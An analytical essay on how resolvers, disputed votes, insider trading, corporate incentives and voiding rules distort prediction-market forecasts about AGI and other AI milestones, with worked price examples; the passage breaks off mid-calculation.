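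In spring 2025 a moderator who posts as dreev asked traders what to do, and the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* include several proposals. One was to copy the market behind Manifold's AI countdown clock, which uses a strict Turing test. In dreev's version, the judges are experts in AI and the human participants have doctorate-level knowledge of a science. Another was the "drop-in remote worker", an idea from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. An AI would count as AGI if it could do everything a remote employee does, including video calls, email, coding and using any website, at least as well as people do. Other suggestions were to copy a Metaculus question or to void the whole series and start again.

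People who replied had read the same description very differently. One trader had put money in because he thought a Turing test was a bad criterion and assumed the market would resolve YES only when AGI was obvious to ordinary people. Another thought that learning from experience was the whole point, so a remote worker without that ability shouldn't count. Someone else pointed out that AI companies train their models not to deceive people, so a market that required an AI to pass for human could resolve a year or two late. One trader thought the criteria were already clear and asked why anyone would change them.

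One commenter also objected to the people deciding, and wanted moderators with no bets in these or related markets, because traders were already trying to profit from the possible replacements. Dreev was betting heavily on NO and said so repeatedly. Later that year, in a summary in the comments on the 2026 market, dreev expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy than the Turing test, and joked about choosing the Turing test to avoid looking biased. But most traders seemed likely to object, since many had apparently bet NO on the understanding that RemNi wouldn't accept any Turing test.

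On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, announced that the series would follow a different Manifold market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* If that market resolves NO for a given year and every earlier one, RemNi's market for that deadline resolves NO too. If it resolves YES, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty". A YES there is therefore necessary, but may not be enough, for RemNi's market to resolve YES.

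Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* belongs to dreev and had 40 traders in spring 2025, while RemNi's 2026 market had 316. It carried a warning that its definition was a work in progress. An earlier version, *In what year will we have AGI?*, required passing a long Turing test, but dreev dropped this condition after traders objected. In April 2025 dreev recommended a definition from a Google DeepMind paper that has several levels of performance, but had not yet settled whether "competent", "expert" or "virtuoso" would count. Dreev also trades in this market, and has promised to explain the reasoning behind any ruling and to hand over the final decision if necessary.

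This was a reasonable decision given the choices available, because it kept the markets open and respected the widespread view that RemNi had meant something demanding. But anyone who had bet YES because the description seemed easy to satisfy faced two new obstacles. Suppose dreev's market has a 10% chance of resolving YES by some deadline, and there is then an 80% chance that the moderators would agree after discussing it. A YES contract in RemNi's market is worth 8 cents, two cents less than if the moderators were certain to agree.

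### How the resolver gets into the price

When a trader asked why the price in the 2027 market had dropped, another suggested that people had realised the creator was gone and that the moderators would be "predictably more conservative". Someone else blamed fading excitement about OpenAI's o3 model. We can't tell from the price history which explanation was right, but if it was the one about moderators, the price could have dropped without anyone changing their opinion of AI.

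Before the moderators decided, a careful trader could have worked out a price by averaging over the possible rulings. Suppose she thought that an AI had a 12% chance of passing the strict Turing test by the deadline, a 5% chance of qualifying as a remote worker and a 2% chance of meeting the "learns from experience" reading. If she gave these readings a 40%, 40% and 20% chance of being the one the moderators would choose, a YES contract was worth

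0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.2 cents.

Once the moderators chose the remote worker, it was worth 5 cents. A price chart would show a fall of almost a third, which a reader might easily mistake for bad news about AI.

Sometimes the event has already happened, and the price reflects only how traders expect the resolver to rule. Strategy, a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin, sold some in May 2026 but did not disclose the sale until 1 June, after the deadline of a Polymarket contract on whether it would sell. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* reported that YES was trading at 12 cents after the disclosure. Traders were betting on whether the token holders who would resolve the contract would count a sale made before the deadline but announced after it. A question with a year-end deadline would raise the same problem if an AI company finished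 a system in December and described it in January.

Traders also openly forecast how named judges will rule. In the comments on Manifold's olympiad market, one trader discussed whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its two judges, would count a capability that existed by the end of 2025 even if no AI had won at the contest itself. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* forecasts only the opinion of people who answer Manifold polls. Its creator repeats a poll every January, and the market resolves to the first year that more than half of respondents say had AGI. Their opinion may be worth knowing, but the group answering could change from year to year.

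The resolver affects *a* and *b*, the chances that the question resolves yes when the milestone has and hasn't been reached, as much as the wording does. Both are higher with a generous resolver than with a strict one.

### One bet and several graders

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, bet a commenter $100 that AI would soon be able to combine the parts of a scene correctly in a picture. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the image models of the time tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

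Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a bet whose terms look precise. An AI would produce ten pictures for each of five prompts, and Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, at least one picture was correct "in every particular" for three of the five. If Alexander and his opponent disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he gave Google's Imagen three passes out of five: a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he made some allowance for a robot that didn't look much like a farmer.

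Commenters objected, and Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. The raters accepted the cat but split five to five on the llama, because some thought the bell was a globe or wasn't attached. Nobody thought the robot was a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Alexander then agreed to wait.

Surge AI repeated the test in January 2024 with two newer models. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 passed the cat and farmer prompts, and Midjourney failed all of them. Late that year, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, scored Google's Imagen 3 at four out of five, using only four pictures per prompt. Alexander counted three passes in Imagen 3 pictures from the same month.

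| Pictures from | Model | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI's raters | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | Surge AI's raters | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | LessWrong post | 4 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander | 5 of 5 |

Gwern settled the matter in June 2025 by agreeing that Alexander had clearly won. Even then, he had to use a little discretion, counting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

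The date of "victory" could be September 2022, December 2024 or June 2025 under the same written terms. This mattered to forecasters. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), which opened that December, asked whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Chen is the founder of Surge AI. The page shows a Community Prediction of 90%, and the question resolved no. Alexander reports that prediction market users had put the chance at 62%, and that some were furious with Chen.

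Those forecasters may have overestimated the models. But Chen's team had published its verdict on Imagen before the question opened, and forecasters who read it had good evidence that he would be strict about llamas.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specifics but disputed the larger claim that AI had mastered this kind of combination. No judge of the bet could have settled that claim, because the bet covered only five prompts.

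### A plain word, decided by vote

The meaning of an ordinary word can be as open to dispute as that of a technical one. Traders on Polymarket staked over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. People proposed both YES and NO, others disputed both proposals, and the token holders finally voted NO in July.

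According to Astral Codex Ten, the voters were supposed to follow both their own precedents and the consensus of the media, but the two conflicted. The voters had earlier ruled that a similar jacket was not a suit, when most news organisations avoided the word, but news organisations later started using it. A menswear writer told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one. People could certainly disagree in the same way about what counts as "AGI".

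Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, studied disputes like this one. They collected 140,582 Polymarket events in October 2025 and found that users had disputed 558 of them. Disputed markets accounted for about $972 million in trading. Sport made up 31.5% of the disputes, politics 20.4% and crypto 16.7%.

The first experiment used the 259 disputed markets that had reached a final result. Five language models with web access were told to use only information from before the vote. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result 89.6% of the time, and Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to that rate. GPT-4o matched 78% of the time and its search version 71%.

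This is encouraging for anyone trying to predict a vote, but it doesn't show that the votes were right, because the predictions were scored against the votes. The main safeguard against the models finding the result online was their instructions. The paper also doesn't compare the models with a simple rule such as always answering no, which might have done quite well.

In the second experiment, the models saw only the rules and dates of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, and had to identify the disputed ones. The best model got 57% right and GPT-4o got 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from messy events, such as conflicting reports or late confirmation, and that clear wording does not determine whether a dispute happens.

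The conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. Four models failed to find a pattern in the text, but a better reader might find one. Polymarket has also already edited these rules with disputes in mind, so the worst questions may be missing. Still, the result is a useful warning that someone can spend weeks refining the criteria for an AGI question and then get a dispute over something no one thought of.

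### Machines as resolvers

Platforms and researchers have begun to use AI to resolve questions. In Manifold's *AI Singularity Props*, a small market on AI announcements, traders can type a command to ask an AI what an option means, and the AI can add its answer to the rules. In one answer, xAI would count as having announced AGI only if an authorised representative made an official statement.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an AI system resolves forecasting questions incorrectly. Three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro researched each of 1,499 questions and disagreed on 131. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. A human expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average, and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system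 should have voided. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%.

These questions were fairly easy. They concerned news and business, had to resolve within about three months, and had passed an automatic check for ambiguity, which an AGI question would probably fail. The Gemini agents also tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed the source, and a company's claim to have built AGI would produce many search results.

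Even a small error rate matters for unlikely events. Suppose a resolver, human or machine, gives the wrong answer 2% of the time in either direction, and the true chance of an event is 1%. The chance of a yes is

0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 3%.

When a contract on AGI by the end of the year trades at 3 cents, traders may think AGI is much less likely than 3%, because part of the price can come from the chance that the contract is wrongly resolved as yes. That chance could account for two-thirds of the price.

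### The letter and the spirit

The best argument for discretion is that nobody can write rules for every case. A resolver who sticks to the letter can give a plainly wrong answer, as Kalshi did over a revised audience figure for the Oscars, and resolvers of questions about AI in ten years' time will face stranger cases. For a reader who cares about the milestone, a sensible resolver who rules according to a question's purpose raises *a* and lowers *b*.

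Traders who have read the rules closely and bet on them lose money when a moderator decides that the rules meant something else, and some stay away for that reason. One trader sold his position in dreev's market, explaining that people shouldn't bet where a resolver has to make judgement calls. Dreev replied that trust in the creator matters most, and that an open and fair-minded creator who trades is better than an absent one with vague rules.

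Discretion damages a forecast when nobody can predict how the judge will use it. If everyone knows that a judge is strict, readers can allow for her strictness as they would for another line in the criteria. If half the traders expect a strict ruling and half a generous one, the price is partly an average of their opinions about the judge, and knowing more about AI won't improve that part. The comments under a question sometimes reveal this disagreement. If traders are arguing about definitions, the price is a poor guide to what they think about AI.

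### What a question writer can do

The simplest precaution is to name the judges before trading starts, along with a substitute in case they lose interest or disappear. One such sentence from RemNi would have saved traders more than half a year of argument. An outside judge with a published method is better still. Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* depends on a score that combines ten kinds of mental ability, on which GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 58%. The people who devised the score, or a third party using a comparable method, must announce a rating above 95% within six months of the system's release. The time limit prevents an endless wait, but a system that would qualify may not count if nobody scores it in time.

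Question writers can also work through awkward cases in the text. One RAND Forecasting Initiative question asks whether any national government will publicly declare by 31 July 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been achieved in its country. It lists statements that would not count, including claims of "superintelligence" that never mention AGI, officials speaking in a personal capacity, remarks like "this could be AGI", and a French official saying that the United States has achieved it. Forecasters can use these examples to get some idea of how the resolver would judge cases that aren't listed. Given the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin, any question with a deadline should specify whether the event has to happen or become public by then.

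Existing AI systems make good examples. If a question writer says that GPT-6 Astra does not meet the criteria and identifies the one it fails, traders can see how the writer interprets the criteria before much money is at stake.

Some questions will need changes anyway. The writer should date each clarification and leave the old wording visible, so readers can tell which forecasts came before the change. In dreev's market, the new answer about Turing tests replaced the old one, so the description no longer showed what earlier traders had bet on. If the clarification is big, it is usually better to open a new question and leave the old one unchanged for the people who bet on it.

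## Checking who gains from the outcome

A resolver with a good reputation and a published method can still have bet money on the answer, and so can engineers who know when a model will be released. If a question accepts a company's announcement or test score as evidence, the company may gain from one answer. Any of these interests can move a forecast even if opinions about AI stay the same.

### When buying votes pays

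UMA token holders settle Polymarket's disputes, with one vote for each token they stake. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), UMA tries to prevent bribery and vote-buying by making the votes needed for a false result cost more than anyone could gain from it.

The figures for 2026 leave less margin than that suggests. In June, Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed 19.8 million tokens staked, or locked up by their owners in order to vote. A decision needed 12.85 million votes, about 65% of the total. At the May price of 51 cents a token given in Devor (2026), *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, those votes were worth about $6.6 million. An attacker who couldn't buy tokens from existing voters would have to stake about 37 million tokens that weren't already staked,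 because her own would add to the total. That is two-fifths of all the tokens in circulation, and buying that many would drive up the price.

She can sell the tokens afterwards, though, so her real cost is the value they lose once people realise what she has done. Say she holds *N* contracts bought at a price *p*, and needs *T* tokens that each lose *d* dollars. The attack pays when

N (1 − p) > T d

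The bonds are too small to matter. If YES trades at 9 cents and the scandal knocks 15 cents off the token's price, the 12.85 million tokens she controls lose $1.9 million in value. The profit on about 2.1 million YES contracts would cover that loss, and the contracts would cost only $190,000 if enough traders were willing to sell at 9 cents. A small market wouldn't have enough sellers at that price, which protects most AGI contracts better than the voting rules do.

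The calculation changes if the attacker already owns many tokens for other reasons, or if other voters follow her. Those voters all want to end up on the winning side, so an attacker with a visible lead may need far fewer than 12.85 million tokens of her own. She can also use the same tokens in every dispute open at the time, and Betmoar's dashboard listed nine.

Any premium traders pay for the chance of a corrupted vote makes an unlikely AI milestone look slightly more likely. Corrupting a vote earns the most per contract on the side that looks almost certain to lose, which for a distant milestone is usually YES. Someone can also propose YES at any time, while a false NO has to wait for the deadline.

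### The Ukraine minerals vote

The best-known suspected case concerned a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. Traders had exchanged more than $7 million in it. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* reports that the price of YES rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two governments had announced no agreement. Someone had proposed early that the contract resolve to YES, others had challenged the proposal, and the token holders had voted for it anyway.

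Suspicion fell on a "whale", a holder of a very large number of tokens. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* identified an account called BornTooLate.eth, which had about 1.3 million tokens and voted YES. Some critics claimed that one holder had cast about five million votes through three accounts. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats the result as a security failure.

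Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a more mundane explanation from a Polymarket user called Tenadome. Tenadome wrote that the voters were the same large holders who vote in every dispute, and that most of them had links to the UMA team and did not trade on Polymarket. According to Tenadome, they ignored a clarification of the rules to collect their rewards and avoid a penalty.

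Neither 1.3 million nor five million votes comes close to the 65% threshold, so many others must have voted YES. That fits Tenadome's account, but it also fits an attack in which one large voter went first and others followed for fear of losing tokens. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) use the case to illustrate that fear in *SoK*, their survey of decentralised prediction markets. The evidence doesn't settle which happened. Polymarket's moderators said the result was unexpected but refused refunds, so it made no difference to anyone holding NO.

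Polymarket had been more generous in 2024, after UMA token holders voted that Trump's son Barron had not helped to create a cryptocurrency. It announced that "UMA got this resolution wrong" and refunded YES bettors. Traders can't easily value the chance of a refund when the platform grants one in one case and refuses it in another.

### Voters who also bet

In 2026, Devor reported in the financial magazine Barron's on a random sample of 50 Polymarket contracts that UMA voters had resolved over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the contract, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

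An honest voter who thinks the answer is YES will also bet on YES and vote for it, so votes that match bets don't prove bias. It would be more useful to test how these people vote when the evidence goes against their bets, but nobody has published such a test. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the votes had not changed any of the outcomes. Polymarket pointed out that voters lose tokens for incorrect votes, but this penalty is weakened because the system treats whatever the majority chose as correct.

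According to Chepkova, a Wall Street Journal count in May 2026 linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts, but found a voter with a stake in only about one in five disputes. Barron's put that share at nearly three in four. The true share is uncertain because the two counts used different samples and perhaps different methods of linking anonymous accounts. Both counts are probably too low, since a voter can bet from an account that nobody has connected to him.

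The Journal also found that the ten largest wallets held over half the votes in most disputes. DL News had earlier described chat logs in which a token holder said that bettors asked for votes to match their positions. Its sources accused two bettors of coordinating, which both denied. A voter known as Scout, whom one UMA group expelled, defended voting while holding a position. He told the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest".

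He has a point, since someone with money at stake has a reason to read the rules. But a dispute about a call between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, shows that voters may read very little. Trump told reporters in March 2026 that he and Xi had spoken about the war in Iran, but Chinese state media had confirmed no call that month. One voter with about 10% of the votes announced on Discord, a chat service, that he would vote YES, and the price rose as high as 96.5% without any further news. Polymarket then published its opinion that credible reports did not agree that the call had happened. Dozens of voters switched, and the contract resolved NO.

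Polymarket's opinion seems to have mattered more than any voter's bet. In the June dispute over when Strategy had sold bitcoin, Polymarket also told voters that a confirmation after the deadline did not count, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). The voters upheld NO. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that one trader, who said he had lost $500,000, complained that the voters had no choice once the platform had put the answer into the rules.

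Voters' bets probably add noise to the average contract, because voters hold positions on both sides. They create an upward bias only in the rare case where someone buys cheap contracts with the aim of winning them through the vote.

### What AI company staff know

News broke in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI disclosed neither the employee's name nor the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the original report in Wired. Wired also described 77 positions around OpenAI's announcements that looked like insider bets.

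The clearest pattern involved the 2025 launch of OpenAI's web browser. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, 13 wallets with no trading history appeared in the 40 hours before the launch and bet a total of $309,486 on its date. This is strong circumstantial evidence of insider trading, though it doesn't identify anyone.

The most serious criminal case concerns search data, not AI models. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that a Google engineer used confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. One of his bets was that the singer D4vd would be Google's most-searched person of 2025, which other traders thought almost impossible. OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that Google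 put him on leave and said it had cooperated with investigators.

Companies have responded with rules. OpenAI's policy forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, and its spokeswoman said this includes prediction markets. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported in November that Apple had restricted its employees' use of such markets in a filing. The temptation is considerable, with bets on a single OpenAI model release reaching nearly $10 million in a week, according to The Information.

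### The leaked statement on extinction

A 2023 Manifold market shows how insiders can move a price. On 20 May, a new user opened a market on whether another well-known statement about AI risk would appear by the end of the month. The user knew one was coming. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction, and the heads of the leading AI companies were going to sign it.

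Outsiders quickly pushed the price down from 50% to 10%. Other people who had heard about the statement then began buying YES. The Center feared a leak would spoil the launch and asked the market's creator to delete the market, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. Some of the insiders filled the comments with jokes so that the high price would look like a prank. Several also agreed not to push the price above 55%, which let them keep buying cheaply.

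The statement came out on 30 May. One signatory waited until it was public to bet, and could still buy at prices from 59% to 92% because few traders had seen it. One of Manifold's best forecasters had been almost certain that insiders were trading, but he misjudged the date and lost a lot of play money.

### Do insiders make prices more accurate?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has praised his site for giving people a financial reason to reveal what they know. The Manifold market partly supports his view, because outsiders who read the price learned something true a week early. A forecast of 10% for an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.81, while a forecast of 55% has a better score of 0.20.

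But the insiders knew the answer was very probably YES and kept the price near even odds, because they gained by revealing as little as possible until they had finished buying.

Insiders also make everybody else more cautious. Suppose outsiders think a contract is worth 50 cents, one order in five comes from an insider who knows the answer, and the other traders are equally likely to buy or sell. Then 60% of orders are purchases if the answer is YES (the insiders' 20% plus half of the remaining 80%), and 40% are if it is NO. Someone who receives an order to buy should therefore raise her estimate to 60%, and would lose money on average by selling for less than 60 cents. By the same reasoning, she shouldn't pay more than 40 cents. An outsider with good reason to think the chance is 55% can't expect to profit by buying at 60 cents or selling at 40, so he doesn't trade and the price doesn't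 reflect what he knows.

Rahman and colleagues say it is still an open research question whether the gain outweighs the loss. Their example contrasts with Manifold's. Traders bet $44 million on whom a 2024 HBO documentary would name as the inventor of bitcoin. The film's makers knew the answer, but the price showed no obvious sign of inside information. Traders did ignore several fakes, including forged end credits.

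Insider trading improves AI forecasts mostly in the last days before a launch. An OpenAI engineer may know next Thursday's release date, but she has no inside information about whether AGI will exist in 2035. Insider trading makes short-term forecasts more volatile and sometimes more accurate, but has little effect on long-term ones.

### Insiders who can cause the event

Knowing a release date is a different problem from being able to change it, and the best evidence on the second comes from bitcoin. Researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University studied about 16,000 five-minute Polymarket contracts on bitcoin's price. They found bursts of buying or selling on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, in the last seconds before settlement. The oracle reported the price correctly each time. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract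 design* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that this trading moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones.

People who stand to gain from an AI contract can also influence it if a small act can settle it, such as a word in a press release or one more entry on a leaderboard. A manager who holds NO on "released by 30 June" can let the launch slip by a day, and one who holds YES can hurry it. This makes release dates harder to predict but doesn't favour either side. Manipulation does favour YES in a contract on whether anyone at a company will say that the company has AGI, because one person there can settle it by saying so, while nobody can guarantee that everyone stays silent.

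### When a company's own words count

OpenAI once had a contractual incentive to declare AGI early. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and received rights to commercialise OpenAI's models only up to AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would reportedly decide when OpenAI had reached it. A declaration could have freed OpenAI from a large obligation, so traders had reason to think one more likely at any given level of technology.

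The 2023 agreement then changed the terms, defining AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, according to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* OpenAI was losing billions a year, so announcing AGI would have gained it little against Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies agreed that independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the experts confirmed one. A further revision in April 2026 fixed how long OpenAI would pay Microsoft, regardless of what its technology achieved, which removed most of the remaining incentive to declare AGI.

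The hypothetical announcement contract described at the start was worth 50 cents, assuming a 5% chance that the company would announce AGI if it had not built it. If the incentive from a clause like Microsoft's raised that chance to 15%, the contract would be worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 54 cents, even if nobody's view of AI changed.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has used the term AGI much more freely. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI might start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI." Later in the conversation he put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. On 6 September he wrote that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, this time without defining it. In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) counts this as his third such declaration.

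Huang's post also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Gary Marcus publicly asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He plainly did, although Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day. That incentive doesn't make his claim false.

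OpenAI was more careful. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that he thought the company had reached the milestone, but left readers to decide for themselves. OpenAI's official posts listed test results and did not use the term. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and a slower pace of development.

Huang always has an interest in a YES resolution, but this matters only if his statements count towards it. The stricter Metaculus question accepts a credible statement from the developer, so a supplier's post should have no effect on it. His statements could count for a question on whether "a major technology company" has declared AGI, and headlines might sway a resolver who follows general opinion.

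### Who paid for the test

Even when a question relies on a test score instead of a company's announcement, the company may have paid for the test. OpenAI commissioned about 300 problems for FrontierMath from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The public learned of this in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch admitted it should have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch kept a separate set to check for this.

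In April 2025 Epoch tested OpenAI's released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one in the announcement, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power, so the lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI misused its access. But a question on whether a model would "score 20% on FrontierMath" could have resolved YES on OpenAI's figure and NO on Epoch's. Because a company chooses which of its results to publish, questions that accept its own figures lean towards YES.

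### What readers can check

On Polymarket, a reader can, with some work, compare a contract's largest holders with the UMA voters, since both records are public. Barron's did this with an AI coding tool. The comparison is worth the trouble only for large, disputed contracts.

For everyone else, the price history is more useful. A price jump without news, just after a proposal or a large voter's announcement, reflects traders' forecasts of the vote, so the price from before the dispute is a better guide to the event. A jump on a contract about next week's model release may reflect inside information and deserves more weight.

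If a question can resolve YES based on a statement or score, the reader can list the people or organizations whose statement or score would be enough and what each would gain. This gives a better estimate of *b*, the chance that the question resolves YES without the milestone. The reader can also check that the incentive still exists. For example, a 2020 price for an OpenAI announcement reflected a contract with Microsoft that has since changed at least three times.

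### What platforms can forbid

Banning people from voting on contracts they have bet on is hard to enforce when voters are anonymous and can open a second wallet. Rahman and colleagues suggest secret ballots, randomly chosen panels and larger panels on appeal. UMA already hides votes until voting closes, but this does little good while large holders announce their choices on Discord.

Liu and colleagues propose requiring voters to stake more when an attacker could gain more. If an attacker needs a share *α* of the votes and could gain *π*, voters must together stake at least *π/α* before the vote goes ahead. With a 65% threshold, a possible gain of $7 million would require $10.8 million in tokens, slightly more than all the UMA staked in June 2026 was worth at May's price. Anyone could then appeal to a trusted reviewer, who would take the tokens of people who had voted for a false result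 and use them to compensate traders. In a simulation on past Polymarket disputes, using the paper's baseline costs, rewards of about $120 or less per contract were enough to attract voters in 99% of the cases the system accepted.

The proof assumes that every question has a correct answer the reviewer can recognise. That assumption holds for a question about a mineral deal, but on "Has anyone built AGI?" the reviewer may be as unsure as the voters. Confiscating tokens would then punish people for reading the criteria honestly.

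Polymarket's policy bans trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and trading by people who can influence the result, according to VPN Central's *Google Engineer Charged Over Alleged $1.2 Million Polymarket Insider Trading Scheme*. Roberts (2026) reports in *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading* that Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000. Fines of that size won't deter someone who expects to make a million dollars, though criminal charges might.

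Question writers can use simpler remedies, such as criteria that exclude claims by suppliers and investors and require an outside body to run the test on problems the company hasn't seen. They can also use an average over several weeks instead of one day's leaderboard, which makes it harder to change the result with a last-minute push. Play-money sites can ask creators to disclose their own bets and any inside knowledge. On Manifold in May 2023, this would have made betting less fun but given outsiders a fairer price.

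## Allowing for questions that are voided

Some questions end without an answer even when the resolver is honest and has nothing at stake. A contest may have closed, a company may have merged into another, or something may have happened that the question writer didn't anticipate. The platform then voids the question. Its rule for voiding affects forecasts long before it is applied, because forecasters can work out what they would receive if the question were voided.

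### What forecasters get back

When a market is voided, Manifold undoes every trade. An early version of its documentation allowed a market's creator to "reverse all transactions made on the market - this includes profits from selling shares." Someone who bought YES at 20 and sold at 60 would have to return the 40 profit. Dreev, the moderator who asked traders what to do about RemNi's AGI markets, writes in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that this "invariably surprises people".

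Metaculus staff void a question by marking it Ambiguous when nobody can tell what happened, or Annulled when events are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. Metaculus says both kinds of question "are no longer open for forecasting, and they are not scored."

When nobody can determine a contract's outcome, Kalshi divides the dollar between the two sides. Under Rule 6.3(b), in Kalshi's *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024), "Kalshi may use the last traded price of the Contract to determine the payout". If YES last traded at 10 cents, YES holders get 10 cents and NO holders get 90. If there is no last price, or Kalshi thinks it unfair, a committee of the board makes "a binding determination of fair allocation". Traders have no independent appeal, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, which cites the last-price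 rule as 6.3(c).

Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* describes an outcome called "Unknown / 50-50", which gives each side half the payout when a market "cannot be resolved objectively or verifiably". Traders in controversial markets sometimes push for this outcome, but disagreement alone doesn't justify it, and Polymarket rules it out in advance for some markets.

A question can also have a default answer. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* gives the rules of a market about scores on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. If the leaderboard is temporarily unavailable, the market stays open, but "if permanently unavailable, this market will resolve to 'No'".

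Voiding is usually a last resort. Metaculus staff try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one, unless the question forbids it. Kalshi's Rule 7.2 allows the exchange to name a new source or postpone the expiry date.

### What each rule does to the price

Let *Y*, *N* and *V* be the chances that a question resolves yes, resolves no and ends up void. They add up to 1.

With a refund, someone who buys YES at price *p* gains 1 − *p* if the answer is yes, loses *p* if it is no, and gets her money back otherwise. She breaks even when

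Y (1 − p) = N p, so p = Y / (Y + N)

This is P(yes | not voided), the chance of a yes among the cases that get an answer. It is also the best forecast on Metaculus, because Metaculus scores forecasts only in those cases.

With an even split, a YES contract pays $1 if the answer is yes and 50 cents if the question is void, so its price is *Y* + ½*V*. With a default to No, it pays only if the answer is yes, so its price is *Y*.

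Kalshi's rule gives *Y* + *V* × *L*, where *L* is the last traded price. If the price never moves, *L* equals *p*, and solving for *p* gives *Y* / (1 − *V*), the same result as a refund.

Now take a milestone with a 50% chance. Suppose the question ends up void in 30% of the cases where the milestone happens and in 5% of the cases where it doesn't, and gets the right answer otherwise. Then

- Y = 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35
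- N = 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475
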